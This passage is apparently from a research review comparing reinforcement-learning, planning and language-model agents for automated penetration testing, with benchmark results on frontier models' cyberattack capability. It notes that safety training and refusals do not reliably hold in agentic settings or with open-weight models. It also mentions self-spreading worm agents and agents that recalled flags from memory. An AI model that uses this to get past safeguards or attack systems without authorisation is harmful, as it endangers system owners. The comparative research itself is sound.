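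Simon and colleagues also found that most of the agents did best on networks of seven hosts, although smaller networks should be easier. The cause seems to be the network generator, which puts one host in the outer zone, one in the sensitive zone and up to five in the first user subnet. A seventh host therefore always completes that subnet, and an eighth starts a new one. They think the agents learned to rely on the seventh host's position, a clue that a real network would not offer. Inspection can catch this kind of problem, but it shows only what a policy did on the networks someone tried. It can't explain why the policy chose those actions, and a neural network has no list of rules for a tester to read.

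### Comparison with a hand-made decision tree

Choosing actions at random is a weak baseline for judging a trained agent. In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) object that earlier researchers either used this baseline or asked only whether their agents succeeded. They argue that a trained agent offers no advantage if it needs more actions than a fixed script, because extra actions take time and make the attack easier to detect. Simon and colleagues' later study does not answer this objection, since it compares RL methods with each other.

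Becker and colleagues' own opponent was Penbox, a program that follows a decision tree written by people. It carries out each type of action on every machine it has found before it moves on to the next type. They built three scenarios in a modified version of NASim, each with one attacking machine and room for four others:

- In scenario A, three of the four machines run a service with a known flaw, and the agent has to match each one with the right exploit.
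- In scenario B, one machine regularly sends a password over the network without encryption, and the agent can intercept it.
- In scenario C, the agent captures one machine, recovers a poorly protected password from it and uses that password on a second machine.

Becker and colleagues trained the agents on all 24 orders of the four machines, which is equivalent to swapping the machines' network addresses, to stop the agents from memorising a single arrangement. They tested Q-learning with a table, a DQN, and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which several copies of an agent train in parallel and pool what they learn.

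The DQN could solve scenario A with the machines in one order, but when Becker and colleagues trained it on two orders, none of 384 versions with different settings learned to solve them. Schwartz's DQN had been the most reliable of three agents on a fixed network, so good results on a fixed network evidently don't guarantee good results when the network varies.

The table shows the average number of actions for the other methods. They solved all 24 orders except where noted, and the averages for Q-learning include only the orders it solved.

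| Scenario | Fewest possible | Decision tree | Q-learning | A3C trained on that scenario | A3C trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: known flaws | 9 | 17.5 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| B: intercepted password | 6 | 21.5 | 11.0 (solved 14) | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| C: reused password | 6 | 23.5 | 10.5 (solved 16) | 13.5 | 21.5 |

Q-learning performed best in scenario A. In scenario B, the A3C agent trained only on that scenario needed less than a third as many actions as the tree. It was also clearly the best in scenario C if reliability counts, because Q-learning failed on a third of the orders there.

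In scenario A, the same kind of A3C agent only matched the tree's number of actions, and it earned less reward, 301.9 points against 317.5. Each exploit subtracted 3 points and each scan subtracted 1. The A3C agent lost about 2.8 points per action and the tree about 1.9, so the agent must have been mostly guessing exploits while the tree scanned first. On a monitored network, the tree's attack might well have been better.

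An agent that trains on one scenario also has an unfair advantage over the tree, because it never has to find out which technique the network requires. The A3C agent that trained on all three scenarios is a fairer comparison. It lost to the tree in scenario A, won easily in B and won narrowly in C, averaging 18.5 actions to the tree's 20.8. By Becker and colleagues' own figures, this agent took more than twice the minimum number of actions in scenario A and more than three times the minimum in C, although they describe its attack paths as optimal.

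Training in simulation also took considerable computation. Becker and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of settings for A3C, and each agent took 80 minutes to train on 26 processor cores. Training them one after another would have taken about 70 days for a single scenario, so they used up to 1,000 cores at once. After 8 million training steps, none of the A3C agents came close to solving all three scenarios. The researchers extended the training of the 12 best to 200 million steps, and one succeeded.

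Becker and colleagues are still optimistic about RL, but they concede that in scenario A a simple list matching exploits to services could make it unnecessary. Learning seems more useful when the attack depends on something other than matching, as with the intercepted password in scenario B, though three small scenarios are too few to be sure.

Curtis and Eisty's review shows that the field was still at an early stage. Their one notable example of AI-assisted testing in real use is PenBox, which they attribute to the European Space Agency and describe as AI-driven. This appears to be the same Penbox that Becker and colleagues, two of whom work for the agency, used as their hand-made baseline. The review also reports that many RL models need complete retraining when a new type of attack appears, and cites AlMajali and colleagues' warning that exhaustive exploration produces enough traffic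 to set off alarms.

### Computing the attack instead of learning it

A planner that reasons about uncertainty is a more serious alternative to learning than a decision tree. If a tester has a good model of the network, the planner can use it to calculate what to do without any training. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) argued for this approach in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, years before Schwartz trained the first agents. They modelled the penetration test as a POMDP, as many RL researchers later did, and used an existing solver on it.

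Core Security, which sells testing software, already used a classical planner in its product. That planner assumes complete knowledge, so the product had to scan the network extensively first and then ignore any remaining uncertainty. Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017), in *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, also consider classical planning a poor model of an attacker with partial information. They propose contingent planning, which prepares different branches of a plan for different observations.

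Sarraute and colleagues had regular tests of a company's own network in mind. The testing program knows the layout, but users may have updated their software since the last test. If v₀ lists the probability of each software version at that time, and the matrix U contains the probabilities of an update on any one day, then the probabilities after t days are:

vₜ = Uᵗv₀

These probabilities form the initial belief. Uncertainty is low soon after a test and rises as more updates become possible, then falls again once most software has probably reached its latest version. The solver's running time followed the same pattern.

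With this belief, the solver can decide whether each scan is worth running. In one example, the program had four exploits for different systems, and the target most likely ran Windows. The computed policy checked whether one port was open, then tried the Windows exploit without running an operating-system scan first, because the result would not have been worth the time.

A planner can also work out when to give up, which agents have no reason to learn in a simulator where every network has a solution. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, describe a machine on which two exploits are both useless if a certain memory protection is on. Success is worth 100 points and each action costs 10. After one port scan, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of success, so trying it is worthwhile:

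0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

But if the first exploit has already failed, the protection is probably on, and the second exploit's chance drops to about 5%:

0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5

The attacker should then stop or try something that the protection doesn't block. An agent could learn this from practice only if its simulator modeled the connection between the two exploits. In NASimJax, an exploit either matches the host's software or doesn't.

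### Planning and learning on larger networks

One objection to planning is that it scales poorly. In Sarraute and colleagues' simplest experiments, each additional machine tripled the number of states. With eight machines there were 6,562 states, and the solver ran out of memory on a computer with 3 GB. More memory would have allowed only slightly larger networks, since 16 machines, the size of Schwartz's networks, would have about 43 million states.

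The improved planner first divides the network at points that an attacker must pass through to reach the part behind them. Within each part, it looks for the best path to each valuable subnet, and within each subnet it decides which machine to attack first. It solves a POMDP only for the attack on a single machine, then adds the value of whatever lies behind that machine to the reward for capturing it. With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, it always finished in under 37 seconds on a dual-core desktop. By comparison, Schwartz's most scalable agent failed at 43 machines after two minutes of training, and Simon and colleagues' 2025 experiments had at most eight hosts.

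Breaking the problem up makes the attacks slightly worse. The loss in quality averaged about 2%, and the largest was 14.1%. Sarraute and colleagues could measure this only on networks of up to six machines, where the full problem was small enough to solve. The average loss had reached 4.4% at six machines, and it is unknown for networks of 100.

Hierarchical agents depend on a similar idea, which Schwartz had already suggested for RL. Becker and colleagues call Tran and colleagues' version promising, but say it is unclear whether the agent needs to be split up.

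Ghanem, Chen and Nepomuceno (2022) use the largest networks among these studies, in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning for efficient and effective automated penetration testing*. They group machines with the same protection into clusters, find a policy for each cluster, and then find one for the network made up of the most exposed machine or machines from each. They call this RL, but a POMDP solver computes the policies from a model the researchers supply, so the result is at least as much a success for planning as for trial and error.

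On a network of 100 machines, clustering reduced the solving time from 6.2 days to 2.6. On 200 machines, it reduced the time from 19.5 days to 3.9, and to 1.2 days when the solver could start from the results of an earlier test. Clustering slowed the solver on networks of up to ten machines, where it only added work. These times are far longer than Sarraute and colleagues' 37 seconds, probably because Ghanem and colleagues used an exact solver on whole clusters instead of an approximate one on single machines.

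Ghanem and colleagues also report that their system was about twice as efficient as a certified human tester on the 200-machine network and covered about twice as many possible attacks. They give few details about the human side of this comparison. They acknowledge that treating clusters separately could miss some complex attacks that a human would find.

### Who supplies the model

Schwartz's main argument for learning over planning is that a planner needs a model, in advance, of what each exploit will do. Software and exploits change so fast that this model is difficult to keep up to date. An RL agent doesn't need one because it learns the results of its actions by trying them.

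This argument is weaker when agents train in a simulator instead of on real networks, because somebody has to write the results of each action into the simulator, and the agent learns whatever that person assumed. Sarraute and colleagues took their planner's exploits from Core Security's database and had experts estimate the rewards and the initial probabilities. A simulator's designer needs much the same information. Becker and colleagues say there is no way to estimate how likely a service is to be vulnerable, because internet-wide scans mostly cover services that face the internet.

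Simulators and planners also differ in how they model exploit failure. Sarraute and colleagues treat failure as a sign that the target has the wrong configuration, so trying again is pointless. In StochNASim, the right exploit fails one time in ten by chance, so trying again is often sensible. Simon and colleagues defend this by arguing that timing and defences can interfere with real attacks. Becker and colleagues consider chance failures unrealistic and removed them from their version of NASim, because an agent could get in simply by repeating an exploit. Both kinds of failure probably happen on real networks, but an agent trained with the wrong mixture will either give up too early or waste time.

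Learning has an advantage over an ordinary POMDP solver even if both need a model. The solver needs a list of every possible state, but a simulator only has to produce the next result when the agent acts, so researchers can train an agent on problems with far too many states to list. The agent also does its heavy computation before the test begins, and afterwards a single policy can attack any number of networks. A planner has to start again for each one, although a company testing its own network can easily wait 37 seconds.

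The difference matters more to someone who doesn't already know the network. Sarraute and colleagues' planner knows the network's layout and every firewall's rules from the start, which is reasonable for an organisation's own testing tool but not for an intruder or a black-box tester. Simon and colleagues' agents have to discover the hosts and their software as they go. This is the best argument for training a policy, but it rests on what each method needs to know rather than on measured results, because neither Simon and colleagues nor Schwartz compared their agents with a planner.

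Sarraute and colleagues admit that their paper's title overstates the case, which is why it ends in a question mark. An ideal attacker would keep learning as the software in use changes. If an administrator notices the attack and responds, the problem becomes a game between two opponents, which their planner can't solve. NASim and its successors also leave out the administrator.

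## The case for language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Simulators, planners and decision trees depend on people to describe in advance what each action does, but language-model agents need much less of this description. They read the output of scanning tools, including product names, version numbers and error messages, and write their next command as text. Whether an attack works on a real machine can depend on the exact product version, which NASimJax leaves out. A language model has already learned something about which versions of a product have which flaws.

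A language model can exploit a flaw made public after its knowledge cutoff if its tools cover that flaw. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, on a flaw made public in April 2025. The model had no web access, but it found a suitable exploit in Metasploit and gained access to the target. A policy with a fixed list of actions would have needed a new action, and probably more training.

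Language models can know about software and still be bad at attacking it. Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *APT-Agent*, found that models often invent names for Metasploit's modules and forget what they have already tried. A policy trained in a simulator can't invent an action, because it chooses from a list. The argument for adding RL is that practice can correct a language model's mistakes. The model attempts real tasks, gets real error messages, and becomes more likely to respond in the ways that led to success.

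### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an attempt succeeded and sets the reward accordingly, so nobody has to write out the correct steps. Capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises suit this method well because each one hides a short piece of text, the flag, which the agent is supposed to reach only by breaking in. The program only has to compare the agent's answer with the flag. For other tasks, it can test whether the agent has gained root access.

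The older way to train a language model for penetration testing is to have it imitate human testers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 81 papers, argues that imitation limits an agent to techniques testers already know. An agent that learns from verified success through reinforcement learning can find new ones.

Several of the agents in the survey train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of the group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is:

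Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failed ones.

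| Successes in four attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts, only about 4% of its groups of four contain a success. At a 25% success rate, about 68% of groups contain both successes and failures. The method therefore needs tasks that the model can already solve occasionally. He et al. consider this the main weakness of RLVR for penetration testing, because successful attacks are rare and resetting a real target after every attempt takes substantial resources. Resetting a simulated network takes almost none.

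GRPO limits the size of each update in the same way as PPO. Let ρ be the probability of a piece of text under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximises the average of:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a successful attempt's text by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the agent's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory when the policy is a large language model.

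The drawback is that every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless scan in the successful attempt becomes more likely and a clever step in a failed one becomes less likely. These errors should average out over many groups, but the method is cruder than Q-learning's step-by-step updates.

### Pentest-R1

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a small open-weight language model with eight billion parameters. They trained it in two stages on two graphics processors.

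In the first stage, the model learned from more than 500 published walkthroughs of practice attacks. Kong and colleagues extracted each command and its output, then had another language model write a thought that might have preceded the command. People proofread the results, which came to about 14,000 steps. At each step, the model received the history so far and proposed a thought and a command. It earned 1 point for matching the expert's command exactly, less for a partial match, and up to 0.8 for correct formatting and step numbering. This is RL, but nothing verifies that a command works, so a different command that would have worked just as well earns less than the expert's.

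In the second stage, the model attacked live CTF exercises, with four attempts at each task and eight turns per attempt. It gained 1 point for the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully. It lost 0.1 for each command that failed and 0.2 if the attempt ended with a wrong flag. The model was trained only on the text it wrote, not on the target's responses. This stage should teach the model to recover from its errors, since it now had to deal with their results.

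The small rewards allow the model to learn from a group with no successes, but they also reward an agent for taking longer to find the flag. By these numbers, eight harmless commands that achieve nothing earn 0.8, almost as much as finding the flag on the first turn, and a success on the eighth turn after seven valid commands earns 1.7. The simulators sometimes have a different flaw, which is that they penalize guessing too little.

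Kong and colleagues tested the model on AutoPenBench, which has 33 tasks ranging from simple exercises to real vulnerabilities, and on Cybench, which has 40 tasks from professional CTF competitions. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. The task counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | AutoPenBench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
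| Untrained base model | 1 of 33 (3.0%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Imitation of the walkthroughs, no RL | 1 (3.0%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| First RL stage only | 3 (9.1%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Second RL stage only | 3 (9.1%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Both stages | 8 (24.2%) | 6 (15.0%) |

Removing either stage reduced the successes on AutoPenBench from eight to three. On Cybench, removing the first stage led to two fewer successes, and removing the second led to one fewer. RL on the walkthroughs helped, but imitating them didn't help at all. The trained model also used 31% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process) than the base model on Cybench, so it reached its answers more directly.

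These differences are only a few tasks, and a small change in setup can shift a score by that much. On AutoPenBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nine tasks when it reasoned at length first and six when it didn't, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three with the extended reasoning and five without it. The combined effect of the two stages is probably real, but the experiment is too small to establish how much each contributes. Pentest-R1 beat GPT-4o, which solved seven AutoPenBench tasks, and tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the best score on Cybench. These were impressive results for a model of its size in August 2025.

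Methods other than reward-based training can also raise such scores. He and colleagues list a score of 72.72% on AutoPenBench for xOffense, a team of agents built on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on penetration-testing data. The bigger model and the team design make it a poor comparison for RL alone, but the result suggests that size and design can matter more than the training method.

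### How designs have changed, and what they still get wrong

He et al. divide the history of these agents into four phases, each with a different problem. In 2023, PentestGPT could suggest attack steps, but a person had to type them in and report the results. The next agents ran tools themselves, but long attacks produced more output than they could reason about. Developers then divided the work among several agents, such as a planner, a scout and an attacker, so that each had less to keep track of. These agents still learned mainly from human examples, which are scarce. The newest agents are trained with verifiable rewards.

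The survey identifies three remaining problems: unreliable evaluations, weak performance on multi-stage attacks, and a shortage of good training data. He et al. argue that nobody can solve one without solving the others. Realistic exercises with several machines take a lot of work to build, so few exist for training or testing.

Memorisation is the most awkward problem for RLVR. He and colleagues cite a comparison of the same agent on a fixed benchmark and in live competitions that found 71 cases where the agent had recalled a flag from its training data. Excluding these cases reduced the average success rate by 29%. A checker that compares flags can't distinguish a remembered flag from a captured one, so it can reward memorisation during training and count it as success during testing. CTF exercises also usually give the agent a single known target that nobody is defending.

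The survey's capability figures have become outdated faster than its criticisms. It lists a best score of 17.9% at the standard difficulty of CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical flaws. By August 2026, an agent from Fudan University had reached 91.2% and ranked second, according to *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), a notice from the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG).

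### Giving the plan to a planner

If a language model loses track of long attacks, another program could do the planning. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided the work between a language model and a classical planner in a system named CheckMate. They had first studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.5. It was the best of the existing systems they tested, but it switched between attacks halfway through, skipped investigation, and wrote its own scripts when better specialised tools were available.

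CheckMate repeats a loop:

1. The planner lists every action whose preconditions hold, based on what the system knows so far.
2. The language model picks one action from that list.
3. A language-model agent carries it out, using a command template that people prepared in advance.
4. If nobody could have known the result beforehand, a language model reads the output and turns it into facts the planner can use.

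Because of the last step, the agent doesn't need to know the network before it starts, as a classical planner did. The list of actions, however, is a return to simulator policies, which always had one. Li and colleagues handle invented module names in a similar way, with a program that replaces each one with the closest match among 3,253 real modules. On a practice machine with seven vulnerable services, their agent succeeded in 84.29% of attempts, compared with 18.57% for PentestGPT.

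Wang, Shi and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 containers, which are isolated copies of real software, each with a known flaw. CheckMate gained a working session on the target in 88% of its attempts and improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20%. On a target running an old version of the messaging program ActiveMQ, CheckMate needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code's first scans failed for lack of permissions, and it wrote its own scanner instead of rerunning them with the right ones.

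None of this required training a model to attack, so CheckMate is as much a rival to RL as a complement to it. People have to prepare its actions, although it can draw on thousands of existing tool modules and templates. The tests also used single applications, which offer little chance to move between machines. A planner should help most in long attacks across a network, where CheckMate's advantage is still unproven.

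### What current models can do

The June 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, is the largest open test of general models on this task. They built ten servers around each of 30 real vulnerabilities, adding one or three services without vulnerabilities as distractions. Each of 19 models received the server's address, some standard tools and a limit such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. A model succeeded if it obtained a working session on the server in at least one of three attempts.

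Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Distractions made little difference, with the average rate across models falling from about 39% with one sound service to 36% with three. A model's success correlated strongly with its general ability on an unrelated benchmark (r = 0.89 with one distraction and 0.83 with three). The best models failed mostly because of weak tools or poor use of them, not bad reasoning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are a low estimate for late 2026. Getting a session on one server is only the first step in most attacks on an organisation.

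Newer models are much stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). It scored close to the maximum on Cybench. Less than a year earlier, Pentest-R1 had tied for first place on that benchmark with a score of 15%.

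Epoch AI was less certain that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May 2026, but those organisations had also begun spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, where an agent has to complete a whole chain of attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview clearly outperformed earlier models on these simulations. A later version completed all of them, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI also estimates how long a task, in human working time, models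 can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then outperformed that trend. However, AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested OpenAI's models on 226 tasks involving current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but neither solved any at the highest of the four difficulty levels. GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Its ability to evade detection was almost unchanged from its predecessor's, at 52% against 51%. OpenAI classes GPT-6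 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework.

These results are very good evidence that language models can attack real software, but weaker evidence for training models specifically to attack. AISI sees this skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. RL may well have contributed to that progress, but none of these evaluations isolates its effect.

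### Cost, refusals and inconsistent runs

A language model uses far more computation per decision than a small policy does. Thinking accounted for more than 81% of Pentest-R1's tokens on Cybench. Supporters usually reply that the total cost is still low. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and under eight minutes per task, about half of what Claude Code needed. That is negligible beside a human tester's fee, though at the same rate, testing 100,000 devices separately would cost $68,000. Training can also reduce the cost. He et al. list PrivEx-LLM, an open-weight model trained with RLVR only to raise privileges, which succeeded 95.8% of the time and cut costs a hundredfold.

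Memory is a harder limit if the agent has to run on an IoT device. The survey also includes a study by Ragsdale and colleagues, who found that a compressed RL policy was practical on such hardware, while a language model needed more memory than the hardware had. An agent that runs elsewhere and attacks over the network doesn't face this limit.

A model may also refuse to continue. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Agentic Security* that models often refuse direct requests for attack tasks. This is only indirect evidence about refusals part-way through a task. Those would be worse for a tester, who might mistake an unfinished test for a clean result. Other interruptions have the same effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues told two coding agents not to ask for human input, but both kept stopping to ask.

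A simulator policy has no way to refuse, but one reply is that language models refuse less often once they work inside an agent. Shahriar and colleagues found that safety training does not reliably carry over to that setting, and it did not prevent the largely automated intrusion campaign that Anthropic uncovered on its own service. Testers can also run an open-weight model themselves. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, such models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones. The gap later narrowed, at least until the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

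Inconsistency is the most serious of these objections, and common scoring rules hide it. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all three. The best result in Luo and colleagues' test, 69.3% with three tries, could correspond to a per-run success rate as low as 32.5%. Newer models have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulations in three of ten attempts. In another of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

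Inconsistency may not matter to an intruder, who needs only one success. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), for example, individual attacks were fragile, but copies of the agent kept trying until one worked. A tester checking a repair needs more consistent results. CheckMate has addressed this problem best so far, succeeding in all three runs on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks. CheckMate's costs also varied less than a third as much.

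### What would settle the choice

Researchers have hardly compared the two kinds of agent directly. Li and colleagues compared the features of both kinds, but tested their own agent against two other language-model systems. Wang, Shi and colleagues excluded older automated systems because those systems lacked reproducible code and could not run attacks without help. Becker and colleagues counted actions in a simulated network of five machines, and those counts can't be compared with success rates on real software.

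A fair trial would put both kinds of agent on the same emulated networks, with the same tools and starting information. The simulator policy would need a program to turn its choices into working commands, and the comparison should count the resources spent on building that program and on training. The networks' flaws should have become public after the language model's training ended, so that it could not have memorised them. Each agent would attack each network many times, and the researchers would report the success rate, time taken, money spent and number of alarms triggered. Some of the networks should have no way in, to test which agents stop when they cannot succeed.

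Testing the same language model before and after attack training would also help, since its general ability might account for all of its results. The policy trained in a simulator needs a similar comparison with a plain decision tree that uses the same program to carry out its choices. If the policy beat the tree and kept working as the software changed, its low cost and repeatable behaviour would make it the better choice for routine testing. If it failed whenever a product differed from those in its simulator, testers would have good reason to pay more for a language model.

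## Whether trained agents succeed on networks they have not seen

An attack agent that succeeds only on the network where it trained would be of little use to a tester with many clients or an intruder who can't rehearse on the target. Supporters and critics of simulator-trained policies disagree over whether the policies can work on other networks. In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) trained a policy in a simulator, ran it on virtual machines with real software and concluded that the simulator was realistic. According to *PentestChain* (2026), however, such policies rarely cope with the exact text that live machines return, which is the recurring weakness of RL in penetration testing.

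Part of the disagreement comes from what people mean by an unseen network. It can be a new network in the same simulator, a network in a different simulator, or a set of real machines. Researchers usually test for zero-shot transfer, in which the policy gets no further training on the new network. They often measure the result as a generalisation gap:

gap = average return on training networks − average return on new networks

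A small gap is not necessarily good news, because an agent that fails everywhere has a gap of zero.

### New networks in the same simulator

NASimJax has a density setting that controls the probability that one subnet can reach another. At low density, much of the network is cut off from the attacker, so there are fewer hosts to deal with and the attacks are shorter.

Simon and colleagues first tested agents on new networks with the same density as the training networks. On networks of 40 hosts, after a billion training steps, a parallel version of Q-learning solved about 37% and PPO about 15%. They concede that neither method produced a meaningful policy.

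They then trained each PPO agent at one of three densities and tested it on 50 networks at each of five densities, two of which no agent had trained on. They also compared several ways of choosing the training networks. Domain randomisation draws a new random network for every episode. Prioritised level replay stores earlier networks and returns to those where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible result. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored networks, such as adding a service or cutting the connection between two subnets.

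With 16 hosts, neither the method nor the training density made much difference. With 26 or 40 hosts, the agents trained at the lowest density did best at every density tested. Simon and colleagues think sparse networks act as a curriculum, because the agent learns on short attacks before it faces long ones.

The training method mattered most when the training networks were dense. With 26 hosts, agents with a recurrent memory solved about 19% of the test networks when trained with domain randomisation, but more than 90% when trained with ACCEL or either of two versions of prioritised level replay. With 40 hosts, the two versions of replay reached about 72% and 55%, and ACCEL about 31%.

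Policies can therefore transfer very well within a simulator if researchers choose the training networks carefully. But this experiment varied only the density. The number of hosts, the software mix and the share of sensitive hosts stayed the same, and Simon and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. The action mask may also have given the agents information they would have to discover on a real network.

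Janisch and colleagues changed both the size and the layout of the network between training and testing. They trained agents on small networks and tested them on medium-sized ones with an additional database segment, and then did the reverse. They compared two neural networks. The first was an ordinary one with 77,294 parameters and room for 30 hosts. It learns separate weights for each position in the list of hosts, so what it learns about the host in position 3 doesn't automatically apply to the host in position 7.

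The second had only 4,684 parameters and treated all hosts alike. It passes the features hᵢ of each host through the same function φ, summarises the whole network, and scores the actions on each host from both results:

- eᵢ = φ(hᵢ)
- g = the mean and the maximum of all the eᵢ
- scores for the actions on host i = W × [eᵢ, g]

Since φ and W are the same for every host, this design works for any number of hosts. Both networks did about equally well on the kinds of scenario they had trained on, but the shared design did better on new kinds in both directions. It had no memory and no information about how the subnets were connected, so it could probably be improved.

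### When only the addresses change

A far smaller change, to the network addresses alone, can make a trained agent fail. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator called NetSecGame. The attacker starts on a client computer in a small company network and has 100 steps to find data on a server and send it to a machine outside. The agents that needed training practised with five address ranges, and all the agents were tested on a sixth.

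| Agent | Success on the new addresses | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.0% | None |
| DQN, two versions | 2.1% and 3.1% | 5,000 episodes |
| Double DQN with a text encoder | 0% | Training until it stopped improving |
| Reptile (meta-learning) | 2.8% | 100,000 episodes, then practice on the new addresses |
| MAML (meta-learning) | 40.0% | 100,000 episodes, then practice on the new addresses |
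| Language model with small trained models | 51.6% | Imitation of the language-model agent below |
| Q-learning on concepts | 65.5% | 331,000 episodes |
| Language-model agent | 95% | None |

A pretrained encoder turned a text description of the network into numbers for the double DQN, a DQN variant less prone to overestimating values. When Ondřej and colleagues encoded the same situations with four address ranges, the results formed four separate clusters, so what the agent had learned with one set of addresses didn't carry over to another. They report that the agent won every episode on all five training ranges, but their later analysis of its behaviour puts its success rate on familiar addresses at zero. If the second figure is right, the agent's failure had little to do with the new addresses.

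The simpler DQN agents' input contained no addresses, so they must have failed for another reason. Ondřej and colleagues found that one of them, once it stopped exploring, did about as badly on familiar addresses as on new ones. It had almost no generalisation gap only because it hadn't learned the task.

Q-learning on concepts did best among the agents that learned by RL. It replaces every address with a description of the machine, such as whether the attacker controls it and which services it offers. People wrote the rules for these descriptions, along with filters that remove pointless actions, so the agent did not learn on its own to ignore addresses. When several machines fit the same description, the agent usually picks one at random.

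Meta-learning trains a starting policy that can adapt quickly to a new task. The MAML agent practiced on the new addresses for 150 episodes before its test, so its 40% is not a zero-shot result. A tester might be able to get this much practice on a copy of a client's network, but an intruder normally could not.

The language-model agent won 250 of 263 episodes without training on the task, presumably because it treats an address as a label. In 12 of its 13 failures, it used up its attempts on invalid actions.

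The tests covered only one unseen address range and one company network, and some agents had much more human help than others. The failure to generalise is also avoidable. NASimEmu, for example, shuffles the numbering of hosts and subnets at the start of every episode so that agents can't memorise it. Still, a policy can perform very well on a fixed network while depending on details that an administrator could quickly change.

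### A different simulator

Simulators differ in what an agent can observe and do, so a policy trained in one can't run directly in another. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) regard moving a policy between simulators as the same kind of problem as moving it to a real network, but easier to study because both environments are known. They trained a PPO policy in the CyberWheel simulator, then used it without retraining in NetSecGame, which is fairly similar to CyberWheel, and in CyberBattleSim, which is much less similar.

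A policy π trained in simulator A needs two translations to work in simulator B:

action in B = ψ(π(φ(observation in B)))

Saika and colleagues wrote the functions φ and ψ by hand. The function φ puts the observation into a form the policy can use, recording for each host how far the attack has progressed, whether the agent can reach the host and whether the host is the target. The policy only has to choose which host to attack next, and ψ turns that choice into a suitable action that exists in B.

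Even after this translation, the same feature can have very different typical values in the two simulators, so the researchers added a learned encoder. A second neural network, the discriminator, is trained to identify which simulator an observation came from, and the encoder is trained to make this impossible. To stop the encoder from making every observation look the same, a third network must be able to reconstruct the original features from the encoder's output.

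The table shows the success rates. The NetSecGame figures come from three runs of 500 episodes each, and the CyberBattleSim figures come from 20 episodes.

| Method | CyberWheel (training) | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
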